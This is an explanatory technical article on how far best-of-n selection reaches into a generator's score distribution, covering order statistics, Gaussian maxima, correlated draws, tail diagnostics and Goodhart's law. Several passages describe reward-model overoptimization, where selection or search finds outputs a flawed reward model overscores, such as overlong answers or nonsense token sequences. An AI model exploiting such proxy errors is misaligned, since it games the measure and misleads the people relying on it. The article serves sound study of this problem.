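# How far best-of-n selection can reach into the tails of a generator's output distribution

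## What best-of-n selection does, and the two limits on it

Best-of-n selection is a simple way to get a better output from a random generator: draw n candidates, score each one, and keep the one with the highest score. Engineers use it mostly with language models. A second model, usually a reward model trained to predict which answers people would prefer, scores the language model's answers, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. According to OpenAI's post on the mathematics of the method, picking the best of four answers brought a significant gain in human preference for WebGPT, a system that browsed the web to answer questions. Picking the best of 64 beat a version that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to raise its scores, though the comparison was not quite even because the best-of-64 system got to visit many more websites.

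The candidates come from the generator, a fixed probability distribution over outputs, such as a language model answering one prompt. A proxy score ranks the candidates. It stands in for the true value, which is whatever the person selecting actually wants, such as a correct proof or a helpful reply. The true value is usually impractical to check for all n candidates.

The arithmetic assumes that the n draws are independent, that the generator doesn't change, and that selection is one-shot, meaning the winner is not used to train the generator or seed a new batch. These assumptions are easy to break without noticing. A model that rereads its first attempt before writing the second is no longer drawing independently, and a model set to always give its most likely answer produces n copies of one draw. Reinforcement learning breaks the assumption of an unchanged generator because each training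 step starts from the model the previous step produced, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Best-of-n selection, by contrast, always searches near the same starting point.

### The rank of the winner

Let F(s) be the fraction of the generator's outputs that score below s, and suppose that ties never happen. A single draw scores below s with probability F(s). The highest of n scores is below s exactly when all n draws score below s. Because the draws are independent, the probability of this is F(s)^n.

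The score quantile u of an output is the fraction of the generator's outputs that score below it, a number from 0 to 1. A random draw's quantile is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so it is below u with probability u. The winner of n draws has a quantile below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating u^n gives the density of the winner's quantile, n·u^(n−1), whose mean is n/(n+1).

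| | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of the winner's quantile | 1 | 4u^3 | 100u^99 |
| Mean quantile | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.990 |
| Range holding the middle 90% of winners | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.47 to 0.99 | 0.970 to 0.9995 |
| Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | 1% | 3.9% | 63% |
| Chance that the winner is in the top 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.5% |

Four draws make a mediocre result unlikely but rarely find an exceptional one. The winner comes from the bottom half of the generator's outputs in only one of sixteen runs, and from the top 1% in only about one of 25. With a hundred draws, a winner from the bottom half is practically impossible, but in 37% of runs none of the draws reaches the top 1%. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of winners above the 99th percentile at about half for n = 64; the exact figure is 47%.

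The calculation depends only on the order of the scores, not on what they measure or how they are distributed. Any transformation that preserves this order leaves the selected output unchanged. The law therefore holds regardless of how good the reward model is.

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, compared the formula with real scores from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and prompt collection, with 100 prompts in each and 960 scored answers per prompt. From n = 80 upward, the winner's average rank fell short of n/(n+1) by about 0.001 at most. Any pool of scores without ties gives n/(n+1) exactly, so the comparison could reveal only the effect of ties. Ties were common because low numerical precision left only 6 to 40% distinct values in an average pool, depending on the combination. The small shortfall shows that such fine-grained ties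 do little harm. If the score is merely pass or fail, F(s)^n still holds, but ranks within the passing group mean nothing, and all that matters is whether at least one of the n answers passes.

The law also applies only when n is fixed in advance. Someone who draws answers one at a time can stop early after a high-scoring one, and Jacobson and colleagues calculate how many draws this can save. With an average of N draws, the best possible stopping rule reaches a mean quantile of 1 − 1/(2N), so it matches the best of 40 with 48.75% fewer draws on average. This is a large saving in computation, but it extends the reach into the tail only about as much as doubling n would.

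### How high the score, and which outputs

The quantile law determines the selected output's rank, but not its score or what kind of output it can be.

The generator's quantile function gives the score at each rank. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) proves, with an argument similar to the one above, that the expected top score is the average of this function under the density n·u^(n−1). The gap between the average answer's score and the 99th percentile can be small or large, depending on the reward model. The first limit on best-of-n selection is that the expected top score usually rises slowly with n. When scores follow a bell curve, it is about the square root of 2 ln n standard deviations above the mean, so each further standard deviation requires multiplying the number of draws by a larger factor than the one before.

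The second limit is that best-of-n can select only from the n outputs the generator produces, however well others would have scored. If the generator gives a class of outputs probability p, that class is unlikely to appear before about 1/p draws.

Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives some nonsense phrase an enormous score, and the language model writes that phrase once in a billion answers. Best-of-100 selection will return it about once in ten million runs, though a method that could build the phrase piece by piece might find it quickly. If the language model instead writes the phrase once in fifty answers, best-of-100 returns it in 87% of runs. The size of the undeserved score doesn't affect either figure, provided it is high enough to beat the other answers.

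### Goodhart's law, and two ways a proxy fails

Both limits are drawbacks, but they can also be a protection because the proxy score is not the true value. The usual summary of this problem is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Gao and colleagues trace the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

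*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that the law covers, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant. Two of them, causal and adversarial Goodhart, require an intervention in the system or an agent with its own goals. The other two require only selection, and these matter for a fixed generator.

Regressional Goodhart means that selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. If a company gives a hundred applicants an exam and hires the top scorer, that person is probably able but was probably also lucky on the day, and would on average do somewhat worse on a second exam. Gao and colleagues give the size of the shortfall for the simplest case, in which the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise and both follow bell curves. For each extra point of score, the expected true value then rises by the variance of the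 true value divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above the average score has an expected true value one point above average. Every inexact measure has this effect. In this simple case, though, a higher score still means a higher expected true value, so taking the top scorer remains the right choice.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of Garrabrant's original list, objects that regressional effects do not feel like what Goodhart's law was about, and that a definition that includes them is very wide. This seems a fair point about the name, but anyone choosing n still has to distinguish a shortfall from a decline, because only a decline is a reason to stop drawing samples.

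Extremal Goodhart is the more dangerous kind, in which the relation between proxy and true value that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. Among ordinary people, a taller basketball player is a reasonable bet, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so that a formula linking measured wind speed to storm damage fails in the most damaging storms. They attribute such failures either to a proxy that was a simplification and fits badly outside the ordinary range, or to a change in the relation itself once the proxy passes some threshold.

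Reward models offer an example of the first route. Gao and colleagues note that if longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after length stops helping. They had seen models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Such failures differ from independent noise because the error depends on which cases one examines. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a mathematical essay, models the proxy's error as independent of the true value, and a reader objected on this point. The reader wrote that smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but that the correlation disappears in a world with far more lifeless replicas of people than people.

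### Why reach decides whether extremal Goodhart appears

Regressional Goodhart is present from the second draw onward. Extremal Goodhart starts to matter only when selection begins to return outputs from the region where the proxy fails, which is why the reach of the method is worth calculating. Manheim and Garrabrant describe selection as a regulator permitting only what scores above a threshold, with no stated limit on how high he can set it. In best-of-n selection, the user can choose only n, and the density n·u^(n−1) then determines how often the winner comes from any given part of the top of the distribution.

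Gui and colleagues turn this into a bound. If two proxies are equally informative except in the top fraction δ of scores, where one of them fails, the average true value of their winners can differ by at most 1 − (1−δ)^n times the full range of true value. That factor is the chance that at least one of the n draws lands in the top fraction δ. If the proxy fails in the top thousandth and true value runs from 0 to 1, the failure can lower the winners' average true value by at most 0.004 at n = 4, 0.095 at n = 100, and 0.63 at n = 1,000. A trial at n = 4 therefore provides almost no evidence about n = 1,000, even if it goes perfectly, because it rarely samples the outputs that would decide the result at n = 1,000.

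The fraction δ is measured over the generator's own outputs, so an output that looks bizarre to a person or lies far outside the reward model's training data may not be rare for the generator. Suppose a reward model gives its highest scores to answers that are far too long. If the generator writes such an answer one time in twenty, best-of-20 selection returns one in 64% of runs, and the slow growth of the top score does not prevent this. If the generator writes one only once in ten thousand answers, selection needs an n of about 10,000 to return one as often.

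## Estimating the highest score n draws will reach

To convert the winner's rank into a score, we need to know how the scores are distributed. The usual starting point is a Gaussian, or bell curve. Real proxy scores can have a heavier or lighter tail than a Gaussian, which changes the answers below.

The expected maximum of n draws from any Gaussian is the expected maximum for a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores, plus their mean. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online guide with code, gives the example of five draws. The best of five averages 1.163 when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so it averages 10 + 2 × 1.163, or 12.33, when the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2.

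### An upper bound in four lines

Call the scores X₁ to Xₙ and the highest of them M. The proof needs one fact about the Gaussian, its moment generating function: for any number t, the average of e^(tX) is e^(t²/2). *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) sets out the argument, and *On the Role of Channel Capacity in Learning Gaussian Mixture Models* (2022) compresses it into a single line. For any positive t:

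1. E[M] = (1/t) · E[ln e^(tM)], since the logarithm undoes the exponential.
2. This is at most (1/t) · ln E[e^(tM)], because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality).
3. That is at most (1/t) · ln(n · e^(t²/2)), because e^(tM) is one of the n terms e^(tX₁) to e^(tXₙ) and so cannot exceed their sum.
4. The last expression equals (ln n)/t + t/2.

The sum (ln n)/t + t/2 is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where each term equals √(2 ln n)/2. So the expected maximum is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean.

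This upper bound on the expected maximum, about 1.41 √(ln n), holds even if the draws depend on one another, as long as each score on its own is Gaussian. For independent draws, *Representative Action Selection* also gives a lower bound, taken from Kamath, of √(ln n) divided by √(π ln 2), or about 0.68 √(ln n). The two bounds differ by a factor of about two, which is too loose for choosing n.

### Why the bound is too high at practical n

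At n = 100 the bound is 3.03, while the exact average highest score is 2.51. Only about one Gaussian draw in 830 scores above 3.03, so just 11% of batches of 100 contain a score that high.

A better estimate starts from the score x that one draw in n exceeds. For large x, the fraction of Gaussian draws above x is close to e^(−x²/2) / (x√(2π)). *Exact Recovery of Community Detection in k-partite Graph Models* (2019) gives bounds on both sides of this fraction, which at x = 5 place it between one in 3.50 million and one in 3.36 million. Setting n times the fraction equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives

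x² = 2 ln n − 2 ln x − ln 2π.

The bare bound keeps only the first term on the right. To approximate the others, put √(2 ln n) in place of x inside the logarithm, which turns the right-hand side into 2 ln n − ln ln n − ln 4π. Taking the square root, to first order, gives

x ≈ √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)).

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use this level as the centre of the top score's distribution when reward scores are Gaussian. The average top score is somewhat higher, because unusually high top scores fall further from the centre than unusually low ones. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, prove that the bracket for the average is ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. At n = 100, the uncorrected estimate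 is 3.03. The correction without γ lowers it to 2.37, which is too low for the average, while the correction with γ gives 2.56.

| n | Exact expected maximum | Bound, √(2 ln n) | Corrected estimate, with γ | Calculator formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.56 | 2.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.27 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 3.87 | 3.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 4.88 | 4.87 |

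The exact values come from numerical integration, since there appears to be no closed formula for general n. The exact value is already complicated at n = 5, where *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (2019) gives it as 5/(2π^(3/2)) · arccos(−23/27). *Numerical Computation of Low Moments of Order Statistics from a Normal Population* (Rosser, 1951) tabulates the figures for 10, 100 and 1,000, and the online guide's modern code reproduces their first two to four decimals. DasGupta and colleagues computed the figures for 10,000 and a million.

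The last column is (0.942 + 0.2069 ln(ln n))⁴, a formula that Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) give in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* for n from 2 to 100 million. DasGupta and colleagues recommend an estimate that can be computed in a spreadsheet, the score that a fraction 0.5615/n of Gaussian draws exceed, where 0.5615 is e^(−γ). It is about as good from n = 10,000 upward. If scores in OpenAI's web-browsing experiment were Gaussian, the average winner would be 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for best-of-4 and 2.34 for best-of-64, so 16 times as many draws would multiply the gain by about 2.3.

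The bound's error shrinks very slowly, from 0.61 standard deviations at n = 10 to 0.39 at a million, because the correction's numerator grows with ln ln n while its denominator grows only with √(ln n). By the corrected formula, the error falls to 0.1 only when n has about 350 digits. DasGupta and colleagues conclude that people should stop using √(2 ln n) as an approximation unless n is "fantastically large".

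They also show how the error can hurt the detection of weak signals in noise, a related problem. A statistician has 10,000 noisy measurements, 60 of which contain a weak signal, and counts a measurement as a discovery only if it exceeds the expected maximum of pure noise. In their simulations, a statistician using √(2 ln n) as the threshold would find about 6 of the 60 signals on average. Using more accurate estimates of the expected maximum raised this to up to about 14, with somewhat more false discoveries.

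Because the true average is lower than the bound, the bound can safely be used to guarantee that best-of-n selection will not push the average proxy score past some level, but it underestimates how many draws are needed to reach that level. Solving √(2 ln n) = 3 gives n = 90, but the average winner reaches 3 only at about n = 440. For an average of 4, the bound gives about 3,000 draws, when about 18,000 are needed.

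### What each further standard deviation costs

| Score, in standard deviations | One draw in this many exceeds it | Increase over the previous row | n at which the average winner reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | | 27 |
| 3 | 740 | 17 times | 440 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 43 times | 18,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 110 times | 2 million |
| 6 | 1 billion | 290 times | 0.6 billion |

The increase comes from the square in the exponent. The height of the bell curve is proportional to e^(−x²/2). Moving from x to x + 1 raises x²/2 by x + ½, so the curve falls by a factor of e^(x+½). The fraction of draws above x is roughly the curve's height divided by x, which contributes another factor of (x+1)/x. From 3 to 4, the combined factor is e^3.5 × 4/3, or about 44, close to the exact factor of 43. Each further standard deviation multiplies the required number of draws by a factor roughly e times the previous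 one.

Each doubling of n raises the expected maximum by less than the one before. In Rosser's table, the expected maximum rises by 0.33 from n = 10 to 20, by 0.24 from 100 to 200, and by 0.20 from 500 to 1,000. Going from one million draws to two million adds about 0.13.

The slow growth of the top score protects against extremal Goodhart only if the reward model starts to fail well beyond the scores a batch usually reaches. If it works well up to five standard deviations and fails beyond that, a batch of 1,000 draws enters the failing region in at most one run in about 3,500. The chance falls to one in a million if failure starts at six standard deviations, and rises to about three in four if it starts at three. The five- and six-deviation figures assume that scores stay Gaussian much further out than 1,000 draws usually reach, so the scores from one batch of that size cannot confirm them.

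### How much a single run varies

The best of 100 draws scores 2.51 on average, but the top score varies from batch to batch. Its exact distribution is again F(s)^n, where F is now the Gaussian cumulative distribution. For n = 10, the middle 90% of top scores fall between 0.65 and 2.57. The range is 1.89 to 3.28 for n = 100, 3.43 to 4.41 for 10,000, and 4.53 to 5.32 for a million. Balakrishnan and colleagues also give a formula for the standard deviation of the top score, which gives 0.59, 0.43, 0.30 and 0.25 for the same four values of n.

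The spread of the top score shrinks as n grows because the tail gets steeper further out. Near a high score x, the fraction of draws above it falls by a factor of about e for each further increase of 1/x. With ten draws, the top score is usually in a fairly flat part of the curve, so it can vary widely by chance. With a million draws, it is near 5, where a score 0.2 higher is about e times as rare. The standard deviation of the top score is approximately 1.28/√(2 ln n).

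The number 1.28 is the standard deviation of the Gumbel distribution, which the top score of Gaussian draws approaches, after rescaling, as n grows. Many texts use this distribution for the whole range of top scores. Yano and colleagues warn that the approach is slow, and the resulting error is large in the upper tail. With their constants, the Gumbel approximation gives a 2.1% chance that the best of 100 draws exceeds 4, while the exact formula, F(s)^n, gives 0.3%. For a score above 5, the approximate chance is nearly 70 times the exact one. Zapata (2025) derives more accurate estimates for the far tail than the Gumbel limit, but when the draws are independent and n is known, the exact formula is easy to compute and there is no reason to approximate.

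The highest of n Gaussian scores varies little from run to run, so it can help test whether scores are Gaussian. The best of 10,000 Gaussian draws would score 6 or more standard deviations above the mean in only about one run out of 100,000. If a run produces a score that high, it is much more likely that the scores are not Gaussian than that such a rare event has occurred.

### Draws that resemble one another

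All the exact figures so far assume independent draws. Now let every pair of scores have the same correlation r, between 0 and 1. This happens, for example, when a language model writes one plan and then writes all n answers from that plan, so that a good or bad plan affects every answer. Each score then splits into a shared part and an individual part:

Xᵢ = √r · C + √(1−r) · Zᵢ,

where C and all the Zᵢ are independent standard Gaussians. The variance of each score is r + (1−r) = 1, as before, and any two scores have correlation r because they have C in common.

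C is the same for every candidate, so selection cannot change it. The winner is the answer with the highest Zᵢ, and since C averages zero, the expected maximum is √(1−r) times its value for independent draws. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to obtain the averages for any common correlation from those for independent draws. *Maxima and near-maxima of a Gaussian random assignment field* (2020) also separates out a common component, in a harder problem.

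If scores have mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the highest of 100 independent draws averages 10 + 2 × 2.51, or 15.0. If the draws have correlation r = 0.5, the gain shrinks by a factor of √0.5, about 0.71, and the highest score averages 13.5. That is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which 16 or 17 independent draws would also reach. The loss in draws is much larger than the loss in score because the last few tenths of a standard deviation take many more draws to gain. At r = 0.9, the hundred draws are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. The problem persists at larger n. With r = 0.5, ten thousand draws are equivalent to about 190 independent ones.

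Correlation also makes the top score less predictable. Its variance is r plus (1−r) times the variance for independent draws, so with r = 0.5 and n = 100 its standard deviation is 0.77 instead of 0.43. The standard deviation never falls below √r, however large n becomes. If every answer in a batch follows the same bad plan, the whole batch is bad, and more answers from that plan won't fix it. Using ten plans with ten answers each brings the average top score back to roughly 2.4 standard deviations, close to the 2.51 of fully independent draws, because the winner is then selected across plans as well as within them.

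The correlations need not be equal to estimate the expected maximum. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) states a comparison theorem, often called Slepian's lemma, for two sets of Gaussian scores. If the average squared difference between each pair of scores in one set is no larger than for the corresponding pair in the other, the first set's expected maximum is no larger either. For two standard scores with correlation r, the average squared difference is 2(1−r). So if all the pairwise correlations lie between 0.2 and 0.5, the expected maximum lies between √0.5 and √0.8 times the value for independent draws.

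Correlation lowers the expected maximum less when it fades between draws that are further apart. If each answer is an edit of the previous one but answers ten steps apart are practically independent, then taking every tenth answer gives n/10 practically independent draws. For n = 10,000, the expected maximum is therefore at least 3.24, the value for 1,000 independent draws, compared with 3.85 for 10,000. Negative correlation can raise the expected maximum, but only slightly. If every pair of scores has the same correlation, that correlation cannot go below −1/(n−1), and at n = 100 this limit raises the expected maximum by half a percent.

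The factor √(1−r) also explains an easy mistake with independent draws, which is to estimate the gain from a standard deviation pooled across prompts. The right standard deviation is always that of repeated draws from the same generator on the same prompt. Suppose an engineer collects reward-model scores over many prompts and finds a standard deviation of 2 points, but half of the variance comes from some prompts being easier than others. Across the collection, two answers to the same prompt then have a correlation of 0.5. Best-of-n selection compares answers to one prompt, so it can exploit only the variation within prompts, whose standard deviation is 1.41 points. The best of 100 draws therefore gains about 3.5 points on average, rather than the 5.0 estimated from the pooled standard deviation.

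## Checking which tail the scores have

The slow growth in the previous section comes from the shape of the bell curve's tail, not from selection alone. If every extra point of score made an output ten times rarer, multiplying n by ten would always add about one point. If a score twice as high were only four times as rare, multiplying n by four would double the typical top score, however high it already was.

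Statisticians call a distribution light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than any exponential. The Gaussian is light-tailed, and the doubling example is heavy-tailed.

### Growth laws for four tails

The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem does for the highest of n draws roughly what the central limit theorem does for their average. Take the top score of n independent draws, subtract one number and divide by another, where both numbers may depend on n. If the distribution of the result approaches a fixed shape with some spread as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families:

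- The reversed Weibull family arises when scores have a ceiling and thin out like a power of the distance to it. Uniform scores are an example. The chance that the rescaled top score is below x is exp(−(−x)^a) for negative x.
- The Gumbel family covers Gaussian and exponential scores, with the formula exp(−e^(−x)).
- The Fréchet family arises from power-law tails, where the fraction of scores above x falls like x^(−a). Its formula is exp(−x^(−a)) for positive x.

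*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* applies the theorem to any distribution, which is too broad. For example, the maximum of many pass-or-fail scores is a pass, with no spread left to rescale. The Gumbel family also includes some heavy-tailed distributions. A log-normal score, whose logarithm is Gaussian, has a heavy tail, but its maximum approaches the Gumbel shape.

| Distribution of scores | Expected maximum of n draws | At n = 1,000 | Effect of doubling n from there |
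|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | n/(n+1) | 0.999 | Halves the distance to the ceiling |
| Gaussian, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Slightly below √(2 ln n) | 3.24 | Adds 0.19 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58 | 7.49 | Adds 0.69 |
| Pareto with exponent 2, minimum 1 | About √(πn) | 56 | Multiplies by 1.41 |

The exponential formula is easiest to see with light bulbs. If n bulbs with exponential lifetimes of mean 1 all start at once, the first fails after 1/n on average, the next after another 1/(n−1), and so on until the last bulb, which lasts another 1 on average. The longest lifetime is the sum of these waits.

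For the Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the fraction of scores above x is 1/x². On average, one draw in n therefore exceeds √n, which is 31.6 for n = 1,000. The average top score is higher by a factor of √π because a few runs produce very large scores. For a general exponent a above 1, the average top score is about Γ(1 − 1/a) · n^(1/a), where Γ is the gamma function. If a is 1 or less, the average is infinite.

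Heavy tails also make the top score of a single run much less predictable. At n = 1,000, the middle 90% of top scores run from 2.7 to 3.9 for the Gaussian, from 5.8 to 9.9 for the exponential, and from 18 to 140 for the Pareto distribution, whose median top score is 38. As n grows, the Gaussian range narrows, the exponential range keeps almost the same width, and the Pareto range widens in proportion to √n. This Pareto distribution also has no finite standard deviation, so its top scores can't be meaningfully measured in standard deviations above the mean.

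### The same winner on every scale

These four growth laws can all describe the same selection process. If the scores are Gaussian and q is the fraction of outputs that score above a given output, replacing each output's score with 1 − q makes the scores uniform, −ln q makes them exponential, and 1/√q makes them Pareto with exponent 2. All three replacements preserve the ranking, so the winner stays the same. The median winner scores 3.20 on the Gaussian scale, 0.9993 on the uniform one, 7.27 on the exponential one and 38 on the Pareto one.

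*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) applies an order-preserving power transformation to make a reward heavy-tailed in reinforcement learning experiments. Such transformations can matter a great deal in training methods that, unlike best-of-n selection, use the size of the score.

A growth law reveals little about reach unless the score's scale is tied to something of value. If the score is the number of requests per second that a generated program can handle, a Pareto tail means the best of 1,000 programs really is many times faster than a typical one. But if the score comes from a reward model, the same tail might reflect only how the model's developers chose to stretch the scale.

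Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyze a case where the score's scale has a clear meaning. The generator predicts a number, and an ideal score is minus the squared distance from the right answer. If the predictions are spread smoothly around that answer, the closest of k draws is typically at a distance proportional to 1/k, so the squared error falls as 1/k² and the best score quickly approaches its maximum of zero. The rate depends on the generator as well as the scale. If the density of predictions near the right answer varies as the distance to the power β, the squared error falls as k^(−2/(1+β)), which is slower when few predictions come close.

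Many reward models do have a rough unit, because developers train them so that the difference between two scores predicts the odds that people will prefer one answer to the other. A lead of two points then means odds of e² to 1, or about 7 to 1. If the scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 1,000 draws leads an average answer by 3.24 points on average, which corresponds to a 96% chance of being preferred. Increasing n to a million adds 1.6 points to the lead but raises that chance only to 99%. Both percentages also assume that the reward model predicts preferences as well at the top of its range as among ordinary answers.

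### How to look at the tail

It is hard to identify the tail by running best-of-n at several values of n and seeing which growth law fits the average top score, because the laws look too similar over a modest range. The code in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* fits a straight line in ln n to the Gaussian expected maximum for n from 2 to 300. The line explains 98.9% of the variation, even though growth proportional to ln n is what an exponential distribution would produce. Extended to n = 1,000,000, the line predicts 6.1, while the correct value is 4.86.

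*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has the same difficulty with a different variable, the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model. It trains reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and records the best result of selection as judged by a gold reward model, a separate model that stands in for true value. A curve in the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fits these results with an R² of 0.992, and a curve in the plain logarithm fits them with an R² of 0.990.

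It is better to draw m outputs from the generator for one prompt, score them all, and examine the upper end of the individual scores in three ways.

A normal probability plot puts the sorted scores on the vertical axis and the values expected from a standard Gaussian on the horizontal axis. Gaussian scores fall on a straight line whose slope is their standard deviation. If the upper end bends upward, the upper tail is heavier than a Gaussian's. The distribution may still be light-tailed, since exponential scores also produce an upward bend.

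A log-survival plot shows which kind of tail the scores have. It plots the fraction of scores above each level, with the fraction on a logarithmic axis. An exponential tail gives a straight line. A curve that keeps getting steeper indicates a lighter tail, and one that keeps flattening indicates a heavier tail.

The Hill estimator measures the exponent of a power-law tail. It divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a Pareto tail with exponent a, the logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/a, so their average estimates 1/a. The point where the tail begins is not known in advance, so people usually plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a range where it stays level.

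| Tail | Upper end of the normal plot | Log-survival plot | Hill estimate as k shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with a ceiling | Flattens | Plunges at the ceiling | Falls to zero |
| Gaussian | Straight | Steepens steadily | Falls slowly |
| Exponential | Bends upward | Straight | Falls slowly |
| Power law with exponent a | Bends upward sharply | Flattens | Settles near 1/a |

A single Hill estimate is easy to misread. Standard Gaussian scores give about 0.13 when k covers the top 1% and 0.08 when it covers the top 0.1%. Either value alone could be mistaken for evidence of a power law, with an exponent of about 8 or 12 respectively. The estimator also requires positive scores and depends on where zero lies. This is a problem for reward models, whose zero is usually arbitrary, because adding ten points to every score changes the estimate without changing which outputs best-of-n selects.

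The number of samples needed depends on how many scores fall in the part of the tail under study. With k scores there, the log-survival plot and the Hill estimator both have a relative error of about 1/√k, or 10% for k = 100. Reaching 10% error takes 10,000 scores at the one-in-a-hundred level and 100,000 at the one-in-a-thousand level. With only 100 scores in total, a normal plot has about two points beyond two standard deviations, so it can show that the body of the distribution is lopsided but can't identify the tail. The outermost point on any of these plots is a single draw, and for exponential scores it can easily land two score points from the line, so one outlier is weak evidence of a heavy tail.

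For n up to m, the average top score of n draws from the pool can be calculated exactly without choosing a tail. Each score is weighted by its chance of being the highest drawn, which for the score ranked j-th from the bottom is C(j−1, n−1)/C(m, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Gui and colleagues use these weights to calculate true value for every n in a fixed pool, and they work equally well for proxy scores. The estimate becomes unreliable as n approaches m, since at n = m it is just the highest score in the pool.

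### Why a sample cannot settle the tail beyond it

Suppose scores are Gaussian except that one output in 10,000 has an oddity that makes the reward model score it 50 standard deviations above the mean. A pool of 5,000 outputs contains no such output 61% of the time, and all three plots then look Gaussian. But best-of-1,000 selection returns such an output in 9.5% of runs, which raises the average top score from 3.24 to about 7.7 standard deviations above the mean. Even a pool five times as large as n can therefore miss outputs that more than double the average top score.

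If a class of outputs never appears in m draws, its probability could be as high as about 3/m at the 95% confidence level. For m = 5,000, that is about one in 1,700. Only knowledge of how the reward model works, or an assumption that the tail continues smoothly, can rule out unexpected outputs rarer than that.

A smooth tail can also be mistaken for a lighter one. In simulations, Gui and colleagues drew the proxy's errors from a Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed but looks almost Gaussian near its centre. Their theory predicts that average true value eventually declines with such errors, but it rose steadily up to n = 512, as it did with Gaussian errors. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

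### What reward models' scores look like

In an early study, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested whether reward models make heavy-tailed errors. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) with a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. They also scored 16,000 sequences written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, with Starling only.

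The Pythia-based model's scores for random text were approximately Gaussian, as were Starling's scores for Llama's text. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify. They had a heavier tail than a Gaussian and one outlier on a plot against the exponential distribution. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the result for Llama's text because nobody uses a random-token generator. That seems reasonable, but each of Llama's sequences began with five random tokens, so the 16,000 scores come from many starting points, and their tail can differ from the tail for a single prompt.

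Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the paper also used a search that repeatedly changed individual tokens to find high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output, but Llama would generate it only about once in 10^582 samples, so best-of-n selection would never find it in practice.

In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) try to predict the top score from the tail of the score distribution. They sampled 5,000 completions for each of two partial answers by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The bodies of the two score distributions were irregular, but the upper tails looked Gaussian. A Gaussian fitted only to the top 20% of scores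 had an R² of 0.996 for one partial answer and 0.999 for the other, compared with 0.985 and 0.971 for a Gaussian fitted to all the scores. Histograms for nine more partial answers showed the same pattern.

An R² this close to 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both axes of the plot are sorted and any two sorted tails line up fairly well. A perfectly exponential tail would have an R² of about 0.98 against a Gaussian one. The measured values are higher, so they do favour a Gaussian over an exponential within the range of the sample. But only about five of the 5,000 scores lie in the top thousandth, and they have little influence on R².

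The prediction method has three steps:

1. Take the top 10% of the sampled scores and calculate their mean and standard deviation.
2. Find the Gaussian whose own top 10% has the same mean and standard deviation. Its standard deviation σ is 2.43 times that of the top scores, and its mean μ is their mean minus 1.755σ.
3. Predict the average top score of N draws as μ + σE(N), where E(N) is the expected maximum for a standard Gaussian.

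If the top tenth of scores has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 0.8, then σ is 1.94 and μ is 8.59, so the prediction for 1,000 draws is 14.9. μ need not be near the average of all the scores, because the method uses only the top tenth.

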